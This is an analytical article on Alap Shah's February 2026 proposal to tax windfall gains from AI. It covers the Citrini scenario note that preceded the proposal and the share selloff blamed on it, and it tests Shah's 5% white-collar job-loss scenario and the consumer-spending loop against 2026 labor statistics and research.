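# Alap Shah's call for a windfall tax on AI gains

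## What Alap Shah said in February 2026, and the note behind it

On 24 February 2026 the fund manager Alap Shah said in a Bloomberg TV interview that governments should consider taxing the gains that companies make from artificial intelligence. He expected AI to take over a good part of white-collar work, and he feared that people who lost their jobs would cut their spending and drag down the rest of the economy. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), or the Citrini note, had come out two days earlier. It is a fictional account of such a slump, with Shah as co-author. US share prices fell on Monday 23 February, and many commentators blamed the note. Because of this attention, Shah's remark about tax made news in Taiwan and India.

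### The interview

The widely repeated line about the tax comes from Bloomberg Law's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), published on 24 February, which says Shah urged governments to consider "taxing incremental or windfall gains from AI". The story doesn't put those words in quotation marks, so they may be his own or a journalist's summary of something longer. The wording matters a little because "incremental" and "windfall" mean different things. An incremental gain is whatever exceeds a stated baseline, such as a company's average profit in earlier years. A windfall gain is one that the owner neither expected nor needed as a reason to invest. A chipmaker that invested in AI for ten years and succeeded has a large incremental gain, but it is debatable whether any of it is a windfall. Shah named no rate or baseline, and the only purpose Bloomberg reported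 for the tax was to cushion job losses.

Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, puts the interview on Monday, while Bloomberg's date is a Tuesday. The time difference may explain the discrepancy, since Tuesday morning in Asia is still Monday evening in New York.

The Taipei Times carries the fullest text of Bloomberg's story. Shah said American white-collar jobs would be the gauge to watch over the next five years, and that the effects would probably show up fastest in the United States because it is "much easier to fire folks" there. In China, he said, automation had "rolled through the economy in a big way". Firms there can now do far more with fewer workers, so they often choose not to hire, and consumer demand weakens. He thought the same could happen in the United States within two years. On this account, displacement, the loss of a job because AI now does its tasks, need not involve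 a layoff. Business Today also quotes him as saying, "The smarter AI gets, the more jobs it can replace."

The 5% figure associated with Shah began as an illustration, with no probability attached. In Bloomberg's story he "sketched out a scenario" in which employers could cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. Invezz's *Citrini report co-author urges AI tax after report sparks sell-off* changed this to "Shah estimates". The day before, 23 February, he had been less specific on the live technology talk show TBPN. In the recording, *Why My Article Just Tanked the Market* (2026), he introduces the figure with "let's say" and spreads it over "a couple years".

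He did offer a threshold in the same conversation. If white-collar jobs declined by 2% a year, he told TBPN, "we can skate through", but a decline of 4% or 5% a year would call for action much sooner. His own scenario, a 5% decline over 18 months to two years, works out to about 2.5% to 3.3% a year, which falls between those levels.

For a tax, Shah's list of winners matters more than the 5% because it shows who would pay. Invezz, the only source for the full list, names chipmakers, data centers and "foundation labs", meaning model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large general-purpose AI models. It lists insurers and banks among the businesses at risk. In the TBPN transcript, Shah himself backs two of the three winners, with very different degrees of confidence. He said of semiconductors that there was "no way they won't be the hugest winners here". He thought the model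 companies seemed well placed, especially Google, because it already has the customers and can afford to lose money on running its models for longer than its rivals can. But he could also picture much stiffer competition, and he wondered whether customers might prefer Chinese models that they could run and own themselves. He did not single out data centers on the show, so that item comes only from Invezz.

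### Who Shah is

Shah is founder and chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, the page for a podcast on which he later appeared, describes Lotus as a long-short equity fund that also backs and incubates start-ups. Such a fund owns shares it expects to rise and bets against shares it expects to fall. Before that, he co-founded Sentieo, a search and research platform for investors, and ran it from 2011 to 2020 (Das, 2026, *Meet Alap Shah*). Sentieo had more than 1,000 institutional clients when AlphaSense, another financial-search company, bought it for a nine-figure sum. Shah has an economics degree from Harvard and held earlier investment jobs at the hedge funds Viking Global and Citadel.

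He also runs Littlebird, which makes a personal AI assistant, and co-founded Thistle, which delivers healthy meals. Both came up at least indirectly in the TBPN conversation. His sense of how fast AI was improving came from watching his own teams over the previous six months as they used AI tools that write code with little supervision. When the hosts doubted that anyone could assemble a fleet of drivers to compete with DoorDash, he cited Thistle, which gets half its drivers from an outside service. He called himself "an amateur macroeconomist", which seems fair. He has close knowledge of software and of how investors think about it, but no special standing on how consumer demand responds to unemployment.

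### The Citrini note

Citrini Research has published research on markets and investment themes since 2023 and had more than 119,000 subscribers at the time of the interview, according to the Taipei Times. Its chief executive is James van Geelen, a former medic, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The note is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, looking back on two bad years. In the memo, unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

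The trouble starts in software. By 2026 a competent developer with an AI coding tool can reproduce the core of a mid-sized business application in weeks, so customers bargain harder. In one scene a procurement manager renews a contract at a 30% discount, when the seller had expected a 5% price increase, and he calls that a good outcome. Software firms that charge per user also lose revenue when their customers lay people off, because a client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licenses. The software firms respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI.

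Citrini Research then extends the idea to any business that depends on customers' inertia. AI agents, programs that carry out errands for a user without supervision, compare prices on every purchase. DoorDash can no longer count on people who ordered out of habit, insurers lose the customers who never shopped around, and card companies lose the 2–3% fee on each payment as agents find ways to avoid it. In the scenario, the American economy is in recession by mid-2027. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs and push down pay there too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 driving for Uber. Software companies default on their loans, and by 2028 even the safest part of the $13 trillion mortgage market is in doubt.

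The plot depends on a loop. AI improves, companies need fewer workers, those workers spend less, companies that sell to them see their margins shrink and buy more AI to protect them, and AI improves again. The authors call this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". In engineering terms it is positive feedback, because each round strengthens the next, and "negative" here means harmful. To answer the objection that falling demand would reduce investment in AI, they give the example of a made-up company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have dropped by $15 million while its AI budget has quadrupled, so in this example a weak economy is a reason to buy more AI.

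The note calls the result "Ghost GDP": output that appears in the national accounts but does not reach households as income they can spend. Much of its argument depends on two of its figures: white-collar workers make up half of employment and account for roughly 75% of discretionary spending, the spending beyond necessities that households can cut quickly. On that basis, the note assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3–4%.

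In the story's fictional 2028, the government is considering direct payments to displaced workers, funded partly by borrowing and partly by a tax on "AI inference compute", the computing that AI models use to answer requests. A second bill would give the public a claim on the returns of AI infrastructure, something between a national investment fund and a royalty. Unlike the tax Shah described on television, which would rise with profit, a compute tax rises with how much AI people use, whether or not anybody profits from it.

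The note states on its first page, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." It ends by reminding readers that it is still February 2026, that share prices are near their record and that the loops have not begun, and it expresses certainty that some of what it describes will not happen. Critics still disputed the economics. Fortune (2026) reported that within days Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal that drew on current economic data.

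According to the note's preface, Shah posed the question, he and Citrini brainstormed the answer, and Citrini wrote the note. The acknowledgments also credit Shah with the idea, and he wrote other essays in the series himself. Much of the coverage is unclear about this. For example, Das attributes the "scenario, not a prediction" line to Shah, and TBPN titled its episode as if the article were his. In that episode, Shah defended the article as joint work, saying "we" throughout. Because Citrini wrote the note, the two interviews are better evidence of Shah's own views.

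### The selloff

The note came out on Sunday 22 February. Linas writes in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read it on X. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) recorded a 4.7% loss for a fund that tracks software shares, which left it about 35% below its peak of the previous September. Most of that decline came before the note, since the fund must already have been about 32% below its peak on the Friday before.

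Shah told Bloomberg he had expected "a small reaction", and that this one was "definitely larger than we expected". On Tuesday, shares in the Asian chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix each rose more than 2.5%, and the Taipei Times describes the region's leading chip stocks as reaching record highs.

It is harder to settle how much of Monday's fall the note caused, because there was plenty of other news. On the Friday before, the US Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a new 10% tariff on all imports that day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. Choe's (2026) Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, led with the tariffs, put fear of AI second and did not mention Citrini. Individual companies also had their own troubles. *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Trading Economics, 2026) tied IBM's fall to new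 coding tools from Anthropic.

| Share | Move on 23 February | Cause in that day's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic's model Claude can help replace programs in COBOL, an old language common on IBM machines (*Stock Market Update*) |
| CrowdStrike (security software) | −9.8% | An Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in code (Choe) |
| KKR (private equity) | −8.9% | Its stakes in software companies (*Stock Market Update*) |
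| American Express | −7.2% | Research warning of mass unemployment from AI (Trading Economics) |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | A main example in the Citrini note (Linas) |
| Nike | −3.6% | Reliance on imports, hence tariffs (*Stock Market Update*) |

IBM's fall, its worst in 25 years according to Invezz, probably doesn't belong in accounts of the Citrini panic, though many include it. The evidence that the note moved share prices is strongest for the payment and delivery companies, which it discusses by name and which had no comparable bad news from Anthropic that day. The order of events on Monday also suggests that the note had an effect. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and even rose briefly despite the tariffs. It then fell as AI worries hit software and spread to financial shares, and he reported that people were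 citing the Citrini report as the cause. This isn't conclusive, since traders had known about both the tariffs and the note before the market opened, but tariffs alone are a rather poor explanation for the timing and for which shares fell.

But investors had already been selling on this theme for weeks. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the note came out, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. That was a bigger drop than on the Monday after the note, when TheStreet Pro called it the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) is more careful, saying that a piece of self-published fiction had "partly caused" the decline, perhaps for the first time, which seems right. In any case, a fall in share prices shows that investors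 were nervous and is poor evidence that the scenario is sound.

### What Shah stood to gain or lose

Shah told Bloomberg that his fund generally has "a set of shorts out against businesses" that it expects AI to disrupt, and that it owns "a lot of semiconductors that we think are going to benefit". Shorting a share means borrowing and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Invezz reported that the fund had short positions in some of the companies that the note discusses. If it still held them on Monday, it made money from the alarm that he had helped to raise. eFinancialCareers noted that Shah also heads a company that sells an AI agent, and suggested that he might be "talking his book", that is, promoting a view that raises the value of what he owns.

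But his call for a tax went against his own financial interest. He was most confident that chipmakers would gain from AI, so by his own reasoning they would be the first to be taxed, and he owned a lot of their stock. Investors do not often ask governments to tax their own holdings, so this is some evidence that he meant it.

I wouldn't give much weight to the tax's possible effect on Shah's own chip shares. A short position pays within days, while a windfall tax would need years of legislation and might never pass, and a fund manager can sell his chip shares long before it does. Shah didn't regard the tax as a sacrifice either. He told TBPN that it should appeal to people in the AI industry, since without some sharing of the gains an economic crisis would dry up the money for AI development. Someone who believes that can comfortably favor the tax and own the chipmakers. To his credit, he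 described both positions on air. They are a good reason to check his numbers, but they have no bearing on whether employers will cut jobs.

### The argument, step by step

Shah never set out the case for the tax as a formal argument. It has five premises when pieced together from the two interviews and the note, which supplies the mechanism.

1. **Jobs go.** AI takes over white-collar tasks, and employers respond by laying people off or by not hiring. As an early sign Shah pointed to the information sector, roughly technology and media, where he put employment 8% below its 2022 peak. When the hosts objected that many of those layoffs had little to do with AI, he replied that AI continues what software has been doing to payrolls for decades, only faster.

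2. **Spending falls.** White-collar wages pay for most discretionary spending, so losing them hurts far more than the number of jobs would suggest. The damage spreads because, as he put it, "it's all just one labor market": people who can't find another office job compete for gig and manual work and drive down pay there.

3. **Identifiable firms gain.** The money that employers save on wages, or a good part of it, ends up as profit at chipmakers, data centers and model companies. The premise fails if competition passes the savings on to customers as lower prices, a possibility that Shah himself left open for the model companies.

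4. **Governments can tax those gains.** This requires a workable line between a windfall and the ordinary reward for a risky investment, and enough profit on the far side of that line, within reach of the governments that need it.

5. **The revenue cushions the fall.** Governments pass the money to the people who lost their pay, and consumer spending holds up. Shah saw a particular need for new revenue here, because a dollar of wages yields more tax than a dollar of company profit. When income shifts from workers to companies, tax receipts shrink just as more people need help.

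Some of the premises could be true while others are false. The first two, that there will be a problem, could be true even if the gains from AI were spread too thinly to tax. The third and fourth could hold in an economy with full employment, where a windfall tax might still be a good way to raise money but there would be no problem for the money to address. Only the fifth connects the money to the problem, and in February it was the least developed. The TBPN hosts pressed Shah with the example of a French employee who costs an employer €530,000 and takes home €190,000. He guessed that American government spending might reach French levels in five to seven years if the scenario came true, and said that the size of the whole economy mattered more than the government's share of it. He had not yet finished the essay on solutions. When it appeared, it contained a much larger plan, the American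 Prosperity Compact.

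## Could 5% of white-collar jobs go within 18 months?

The 18 months, counted from the interview, end in late August 2027, so slightly more than half had passed by early December 2026. Shah offered the 5% only as an illustration, so it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. But the argument for the tax depends on losses of roughly this size, so it makes sense to treat the figure as a forecast and ask what would make it true. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "cut" in Bloomberg's report.

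### What "cut" could mean

The Citrini note puts white-collar workers at half of US employment. US employers had 159.3 million jobs on their payrolls in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). Half of that is about 80 million, so a 5% cut would eliminate about 4 million jobs, or 2.5% of the total.

The note is about right that white-collar workers make up half of employment, though the share depends on whom one counts, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no white-collar category. Its figures for 2025 put management, professional and related occupations at 43.6% of employment and sales and office occupations at 18.7%. Sales includes cashiers and shop assistants, so the closest match to white-collar work is management and professional occupations plus office and administrative support. These employed 87.8 million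 people in the third quarter of 2026, or 54% of everyone in work, according to the Bureau's *E-13. Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker*. Five percent of that is 4.4 million. The 87.8 million include 10.7 million doctors, nurses and other health practitioners and 9 million people in teaching and libraries, whom Shah probably didn't have in mind.

If "cut" means laid off, the claim is close to trivial. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, about 1% of the workforce. Even if white-collar workers face only a third of that risk, layoffs over 18 months would add up to more than 6% of them. Layoffs would therefore pass 5% even in good times, and most of the people laid off find other work.

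If Shah means a net fall, there would be 4 million fewer white-collar jobs in August 2027 than in February 2026. The recession of 2001 and the weak years after it eliminated about 2.7 million jobs in the country, 2% of the total. The slump that began in 2008 eliminated about 8.7 million, a little over 6%, in two years. Shah's 5% would therefore mean nearly half the job losses of the financial crisis, from white-collar work alone and in less time. The note's argument depends on a net fall, since someone who moves to an equally well-paid job has no reason to spend less.

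The number of office jobs lost because of AI can be higher or lower than the net loss. If AI displaced 4 million office workers while growth elsewhere created 4 million new office jobs, the total would not change. An ordinary recession could also eliminate 4 million office jobs without AI playing any part. Shah's case for taxing AI gains in particular requires both a net fall in office jobs and AI as its main cause.

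### Shah's other figures

Shah told TBPN that losing 4% to 5% of white-collar jobs a year would be dangerous. Over 18 months, that rate compounds to a loss of between 6% and 7.4%, or 4.7 to 5.9 million people based on the note's count.

On the same show, Shah said employment in the information sector was 8% below its 2022 peak. TBPN Digest's *Citrini co-author Alap Shah* (2026), a written summary of the conversation, repeats this correctly in one passage, but its headline applies the 8% figure to all white-collar jobs. The information sector has fewer than 3 million jobs, so the headline greatly overstates the loss.

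The data support Shah's version, which was if anything a few months out of date. Information employment peaked at 3,115,000 in November 2022, according to the official series cited in *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026). By October 2025 it was 8.4% lower. The Department of Labor (2026) put the drop at 11.0% in April 2026, and by October it had reached 12%.

The headline claim that management and professional employment is 8% below its peak is wrong. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, this employment averaged 70.3 million in 2023 and 70.7 million in 2024, and the bureau's later figures put it at 72.0 million in January 2026. For 72.0 million to be 8% below a peak, the peak would have to be above 78 million, and a loss of about 8 million professional jobs before 2023 would have to have gone unnoticed.

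Even the true figure is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Although employment peaked in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, the sector also includes film, broadcasting and telephone companies. Cloud Y finds that the largest loss up to August 2026, 126,300 jobs, was in film and sound recording, which had a long strike in 2023 and a pullback in streaming. Telecommunications lost 96,500 jobs and publishing 82,700. Cloud Y treats publishing as a media industry, which overcorrects slightly, because the official category includes software publishers and some of the lost publishing jobs may well have been programming jobs.

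### Employment up to November 2026

The latest jobs report, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics on 4 December, was weak but not alarming. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau also cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier figures for September and October. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and among people with at least a bachelor's degree it had fallen from 2.9% to 2.4%.

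The lower unemployment rate probably doesn't mean that more people have found jobs. The number of people in work hardly changed over the year, while the number working or looking for work dropped by about a million. Part of that drop may be statistical, since the Bureau updates its population estimates every January. The unemployment rate alone is a poor test of Shah's claim, because someone who loses a job and stops looking no longer counts as unemployed.

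Job counts by industry are better. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted figures for October, which allow a comparison of the same month in two years.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |
| Insurance | 3,007,500 | 2,917,800 | −3.0% |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
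| Accounting and payroll services | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1,736,800 | 1,787,000 | +2.9% |

The information sector is shrinking at the 4–5% a year that Shah called dangerous. Insurance is shrinking almost as fast, and it accounts for most of the 99,000 jobs that the financial sector lost over the year. But professional and business services, with 22.6 million jobs, grew by 269,000. Employment across the three sectors rose by about 50,000, which is almost no change on a base of 34 million. The total is only a rough guide to white-collar employment, since professional and business services also include security guards, cleaners and temporary workers, and temporary help supplied 74,000 of the new jobs.

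Job losses in the information sector haven't built up steadily either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics singled out the sector's loss of 23,000 jobs in August, up from an average loss of 8,000 a month over the previous year. Losses then shrank to 11,000 in September and 1,000 in October, rather than growing as they would in Shah's scenario.

Data on occupations, which come from a separate survey of households, point the same way. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that the white-collar count (management, professional and office support) rose from 87.3 million to 87.8 million between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. But health practitioners account for the whole rise, and without them the count was flat at 77.1 million. White-collar work outside medicine had stopped growing, which fits slow displacement, but it hadn't begun to shrink.

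Within that flat total, office and administrative support lost 304,000 people, or 1.8%, while computer and mathematical occupations, which AI coding tools would be expected to hit first, gained 204,000. The figures for smaller occupations are less reliable. Legal occupations appear to have shrunk by 9.5% in a year when payrolls at law firms and other legal services grew by 1.9%. Some lawyers and paralegals work outside that industry, but a gap that wide is probably mostly sampling error.

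### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Government, which had made huge cuts the year before, accounts for more than half of that drop. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, up 16%, and in November insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record.

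Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the year's job cuts, about a fifth, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Challenger figures. That is 160% more than a year earlier, but less than 4% of the 4 million in Shah's scenario. The number also varies widely from month to month. In November employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times the October figure.

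The November jump did include new kinds of employer. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, pointing to "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". But his category covers all kinds of automation. Procter & Gamble, one of the companies behind the November increase, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Many of those jobs are in factories and warehouses, and most of the cuts will come after Shah's 18 months.

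Layoff announcements also miss many lost jobs. A company that doesn't replace people who leave has nothing to announce, and small firms seldom make the news. The count of AI layoffs could therefore be far too low as a measure of displacement. It could also be too high, because companies have a reason to attribute other layoffs to AI. Investors would much rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or that sales are poor.

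Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is the case that people cite most. Days after Shah's interview, it cut nearly half its staff, more than 4,000 people, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools. But Block's workforce had more than doubled since 2019, so it might have made much the same cut just to correct years of overhiring. If AI took over the work, Block should be able to keep growing without refilling the jobs or sending them to contractors. It should also be able to name the tasks AI took over, which is the test that Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast propose in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Even if Dorsey is right, it would take about a thousand cuts of that size to reach 4 million.

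### Young workers, AI and remote work

If employers are displacing people by not hiring them, the effect should appear first among the young. Much of the research on AI and jobs therefore compares young workers in occupations with high and low "exposure", meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI models could do or help with. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) cites two such studies as evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations.

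*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and co-authors, tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, which processes payroll for millions of Americans. It adjusts for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so that one company's bad year isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. In the first version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. A later version put the gap at 16%. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline.

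The second study, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026), measured exposure partly by what people use the company's Claude models for. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find signs that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations, a fall of about 14% that was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells the technology and might want the effect to look either large or small, but the two studies broadly agree that the damage so far is to people trying to enter these occupations.

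In 2025 about 14.3 million Americans aged 20 to 24 had jobs, and 26.3% of them, or 3.8 million, worked in management and professional occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If all of these occupations were highly exposed and young workers' employment in them fell by 13%, about 490,000 jobs would be lost, an eighth of the 4 million Shah described. Losses among young office clerks would add some more, but his scenario can't come true unless the losses spread to people in mid-career.

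Researchers also disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring at all. Peter Lambert of the London School of Economics and Yannick Schindler of Oxford blame remote work, in a paper that Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* summarizes. They use data on hundreds of millions of hires and job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs that AI can help with are largely jobs that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work. Taken separately, exposure to AI and remote work account for similar parts of the fall in the junior share of hiring. When Lambert and Schindler put both in the same model, the effect of remote work barely changes, while the effect of AI drops to zero or turns positive. They suggest that juniors are harder to supervise at a distance and learn less when they can't watch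 experienced colleagues at work.

In the ADP data, the AI effect survives controls for remote work, though a crude measure of remote work would leave some of its influence mixed in with AI's. In a sharper test, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard look at firms that have adopted AI and find that junior employment there fell just as much in positions unsuited to remote work as in other positions, which Lambert and Schindler's explanation can't easily account for. Windfall Trust concludes that both causes are probably real and that studies which ignore remote work overstate the effect of AI, which seems the fairest conclusion for now. Exposure scores can distinguish carpenters from analysts but may not distinguish one kind of analyst from another, so in Lambert and Schindler's model a well-measured remote-work score could absorb part of a real AI effect.

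### Easy firing, and the example of China

Shah is right that the law makes it easy for American employers to fire people. In almost every state, an employer may dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so any wave of layoffs should arrive faster than in, say, France.

By November 2026, though, employers weren't making much use of that freedom. A wave of layoffs would quickly raise the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest report showed that number had fallen by 623,000 over the year, to 1.9 million. Weak hiring was the more obvious problem, with payrolls growing by an average of only 67,000 a month over the year before November.

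That pattern looks more like Shah's example of China, where the problem was a lack of hiring. But this example weakens his point about firing. If displacement happens mainly through jobs that never open up, laws against dismissal give little protection. They might make things worse, since an employer who can't easily reverse a hire has more reason to wait and see what AI can do. There would then be no particular reason to expect the United States to be hit first, and Lambert and Schindler found junior hiring falling in all four countries they studied.

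China is weak evidence about AI. Shah gives no figures for it in the Taipei Times' text. Much of the country's automation is factory robots, which tell us little about lawyers or accountants. China has also had a property slump since 2021 that wiped out a great deal of household wealth. Shah argues that automation reduces hiring, which then reduces demand. A property crash could reduce both in the opposite order, because households spend less and firms then hire less. Distinguishing the two explanations would require evidence that hiring fell most at the Chinese firms that automated most, and Shah offered none.

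### Halfway through the 18 months

At a steady pace, about 2 million white-collar jobs would have gone by late November 2026, but the net change was close to zero. To reach 4 million by the end of August 2027, employers would now have to cut a net total of about 440,000 white-collar jobs a month. The entire economy lost 700,000 to 800,000 jobs a month in the worst months of early 2009.

However, the note describes a loop that starts slowly and feeds on itself, not a steady pace of losses, so small losses in the first half of the period don't refute it. Insurance has had a record month for job cuts, and companies outside technology have begun citing AI as a reason for cuts. These might be early signs of the loop, but they would also fit a modest reorganization of a few industries, and nothing in the employment figures so far favors the more dramatic interpretation. A net fall of 5% by August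 2027 looks very unlikely without a general recession, and in a recession it would be hard to say how much of the fall was due to AI.

Three data series would be enough to tell whether the jobs have gone. Occupation figures are not seasonally adjusted, so it makes sense to compare the third quarters of 2025 and 2027, even though the first is a few months before the interview.

| Measure | Starting level | Latest level | 5% below the start |
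|---|---|---|---|
| Management, professional and office support occupations | 87.3 million (third quarter 2025) | 87.8 million (third quarter 2026) | 82.9 million |
| The same, without health practitioners | 77.1 million | 77.1 million | 73.2 million |
| Payrolls in information, finance, and professional and business services | 34.4 million (October 2025) | 34.4 million (October 2026) | 32.7 million |

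The payroll figures for August 2027 should appear that September and the occupation figures in October. No official series will show how many of the losses were due to AI. To estimate that, researchers would need records of which firms adopted AI and when, so that they could compare employment at those firms with employment at similar firms that did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger have begun to do this for junior workers. Most of the people in Shah's 4 million job losses would have to be older than these workers, and there is still very little sign of an effect on their employment.

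## Would the job losses cut consumer spending?

Even if employers cut 4 million white-collar jobs by August 2027, Shah's case for a tax would depend on those losses hurting the rest of the economy. Spending would almost certainly fall somewhat, because people who lose their pay buy less. The dispute is about how much it would fall, and whether the money employers save on wages would return to the economy in other ways.

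### The loop, link by link

The loop begins with lost pay. Many displaced professionals in the note find new work, but at much lower pay. Citrini Research assumes that well-paid people live off their savings for two or three quarters before they cut their spending, so the problem shows up late in official figures.

Next, businesses that sell to households lose revenue, as they would in any recession. Companies with falling sales usually cut their budgets, including for software. In this scenario, however, they buy more AI to protect their margins, and the AI lets them lay off more people. No single company has a reason to stop, because it saves each laid-off worker's full salary and loses almost nothing in sales. Its former employees do most of their shopping elsewhere.

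Citrini Research argues that this loop lacks the correction that ends other recessions. When builders have put up too many houses, for example, they stop, interest rates fall, and building eventually picks up again. A slump would not make AI less capable. But poor sales only give a company a motive to replace its staff. For the loop to continue, AI must also become able to do the work of another group of employees in each round, about as fast as spending falls.

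A cycle of layoffs and falling spending can fade out on its own. Suppose that every 1% fall in consumer spending leads, through further layoffs, to another fall of *k*%. As long as *k* is below 1, the total fall is the first fall multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). The total is twice the first fall if *k* is 0.5, and five times the first fall if *k* is 0.8. The decline goes on indefinitely only if *k* reaches 1, which is what "no natural brake" means here. The note contains no estimate of *k*.

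### What "ghost GDP" can mean

National accounts measure GDP as total output, as the income people earn from producing it, and as total spending on it, and the three totals should agree. All output is therefore bought by someone and earns someone an income, so the "Ghost GDP" that Citrini Research describes can't literally be output that "never circulates through the real economy". But more of the income can go to the owners of companies and less to employees, and owners can spend a smaller share of it on goods and services than employees would.

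The job losses would probably cut consumer spending. Company owners are richer on average than workers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the well-to-do as saving a lot and holding sizable stock portfolios. Companies also keep part of their profits, and households don't receive that money until the company pays a dividend or an owner sells shares. Some owners also live abroad.

But shareholders spend some of what they gain, and well-paid employees save some of their pay. Suppose a displaced engineer used to spend 80 cents of each dollar of take-home pay, and a shareholder spends 40 cents (both figures are made up). Moving a dollar from the engineer to the shareholder then reduces consumer spending by 40 cents. If the dollar came from a cashier who used to spend all of it, the reduction would be 60 cents. Citrini Research itself points out that lower-paid workers spend more of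 each dollar they earn. Losing a dollar of white-collar pay therefore reduces spending less than losing a dollar of other pay, and the danger comes mainly from the large total amount of white-collar pay.

### Who does the spending

Citrini Research gives no source for its figure that white-collar workers drive roughly 75% of discretionary spending. *The Compact Is the Cage*, a critique by annode, says Shah's own essays instead attribute 65% of consumer spending to the top 20% of earners. Citrini's note also includes that figure, and adds that the top 10% account for more than half.

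The 75% figure groups people by type of job and covers only discretionary spending, while the 65% figure groups them by income and covers all consumer spending, including rent and groceries, so neither can confirm the other. A receptionist counts toward the 75% but probably not toward the 65%. The top fifth by income also includes people with no salary to lose, such as retired landlords, who count only toward the 65%.

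The income-based figures can at least be traced to a source. Fortune (2026) links the claim about the top 10% to a September 2025 Moody's analysis, which put their share at almost half, so the note rounds it up a little. Even that estimate is open to question. In the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *K-Shaped Everything + Affordability Crisis + Trump vs. Mamdani Populism*, one speaker called the Moody's economist Mark Zandi very credible but warned that such results depend heavily on definitions. High earners also don't always report everything they earn or spend.

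The 75% looks too high. It leaves only a quarter of the country's spending on vacations, restaurant meals and other extras for retirees, electricians, truck drivers, shop workers and people who live on investments. The figure is more plausible if it counts every household with at least one white-collar worker, but some of that spending depends on another person's pay and would continue after a layoff.

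### The first round of lost spending

Even if the 75% figure is right, the direct effect of Shah's scenario is fairly small. If 5% of white-collar workers, earning the average for their group, stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 3.75% (5% of 75%). Hardly anyone who loses a job cuts out all discretionary spending, though. Many have savings or a partner with a job. Unemployment benefits typically replace up to half of a worker's earlier pay for about six months in most states, but weekly payments are capped, so well-paid people get much less than half.

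The table adds these cushions one at a time. Their sizes are guesses, as is the assumption that discretionary spending makes up a third of consumer spending.

| Assumption about the 5% who lose their jobs | Fall in discretionary spending | Fall in all consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| They stop all discretionary spending | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Savings and partners' pay let them keep up a quarter of it | 2.8% | 0.9% |
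| Unemployment pay raises that to 40% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Half of them find new jobs and keep up 70% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

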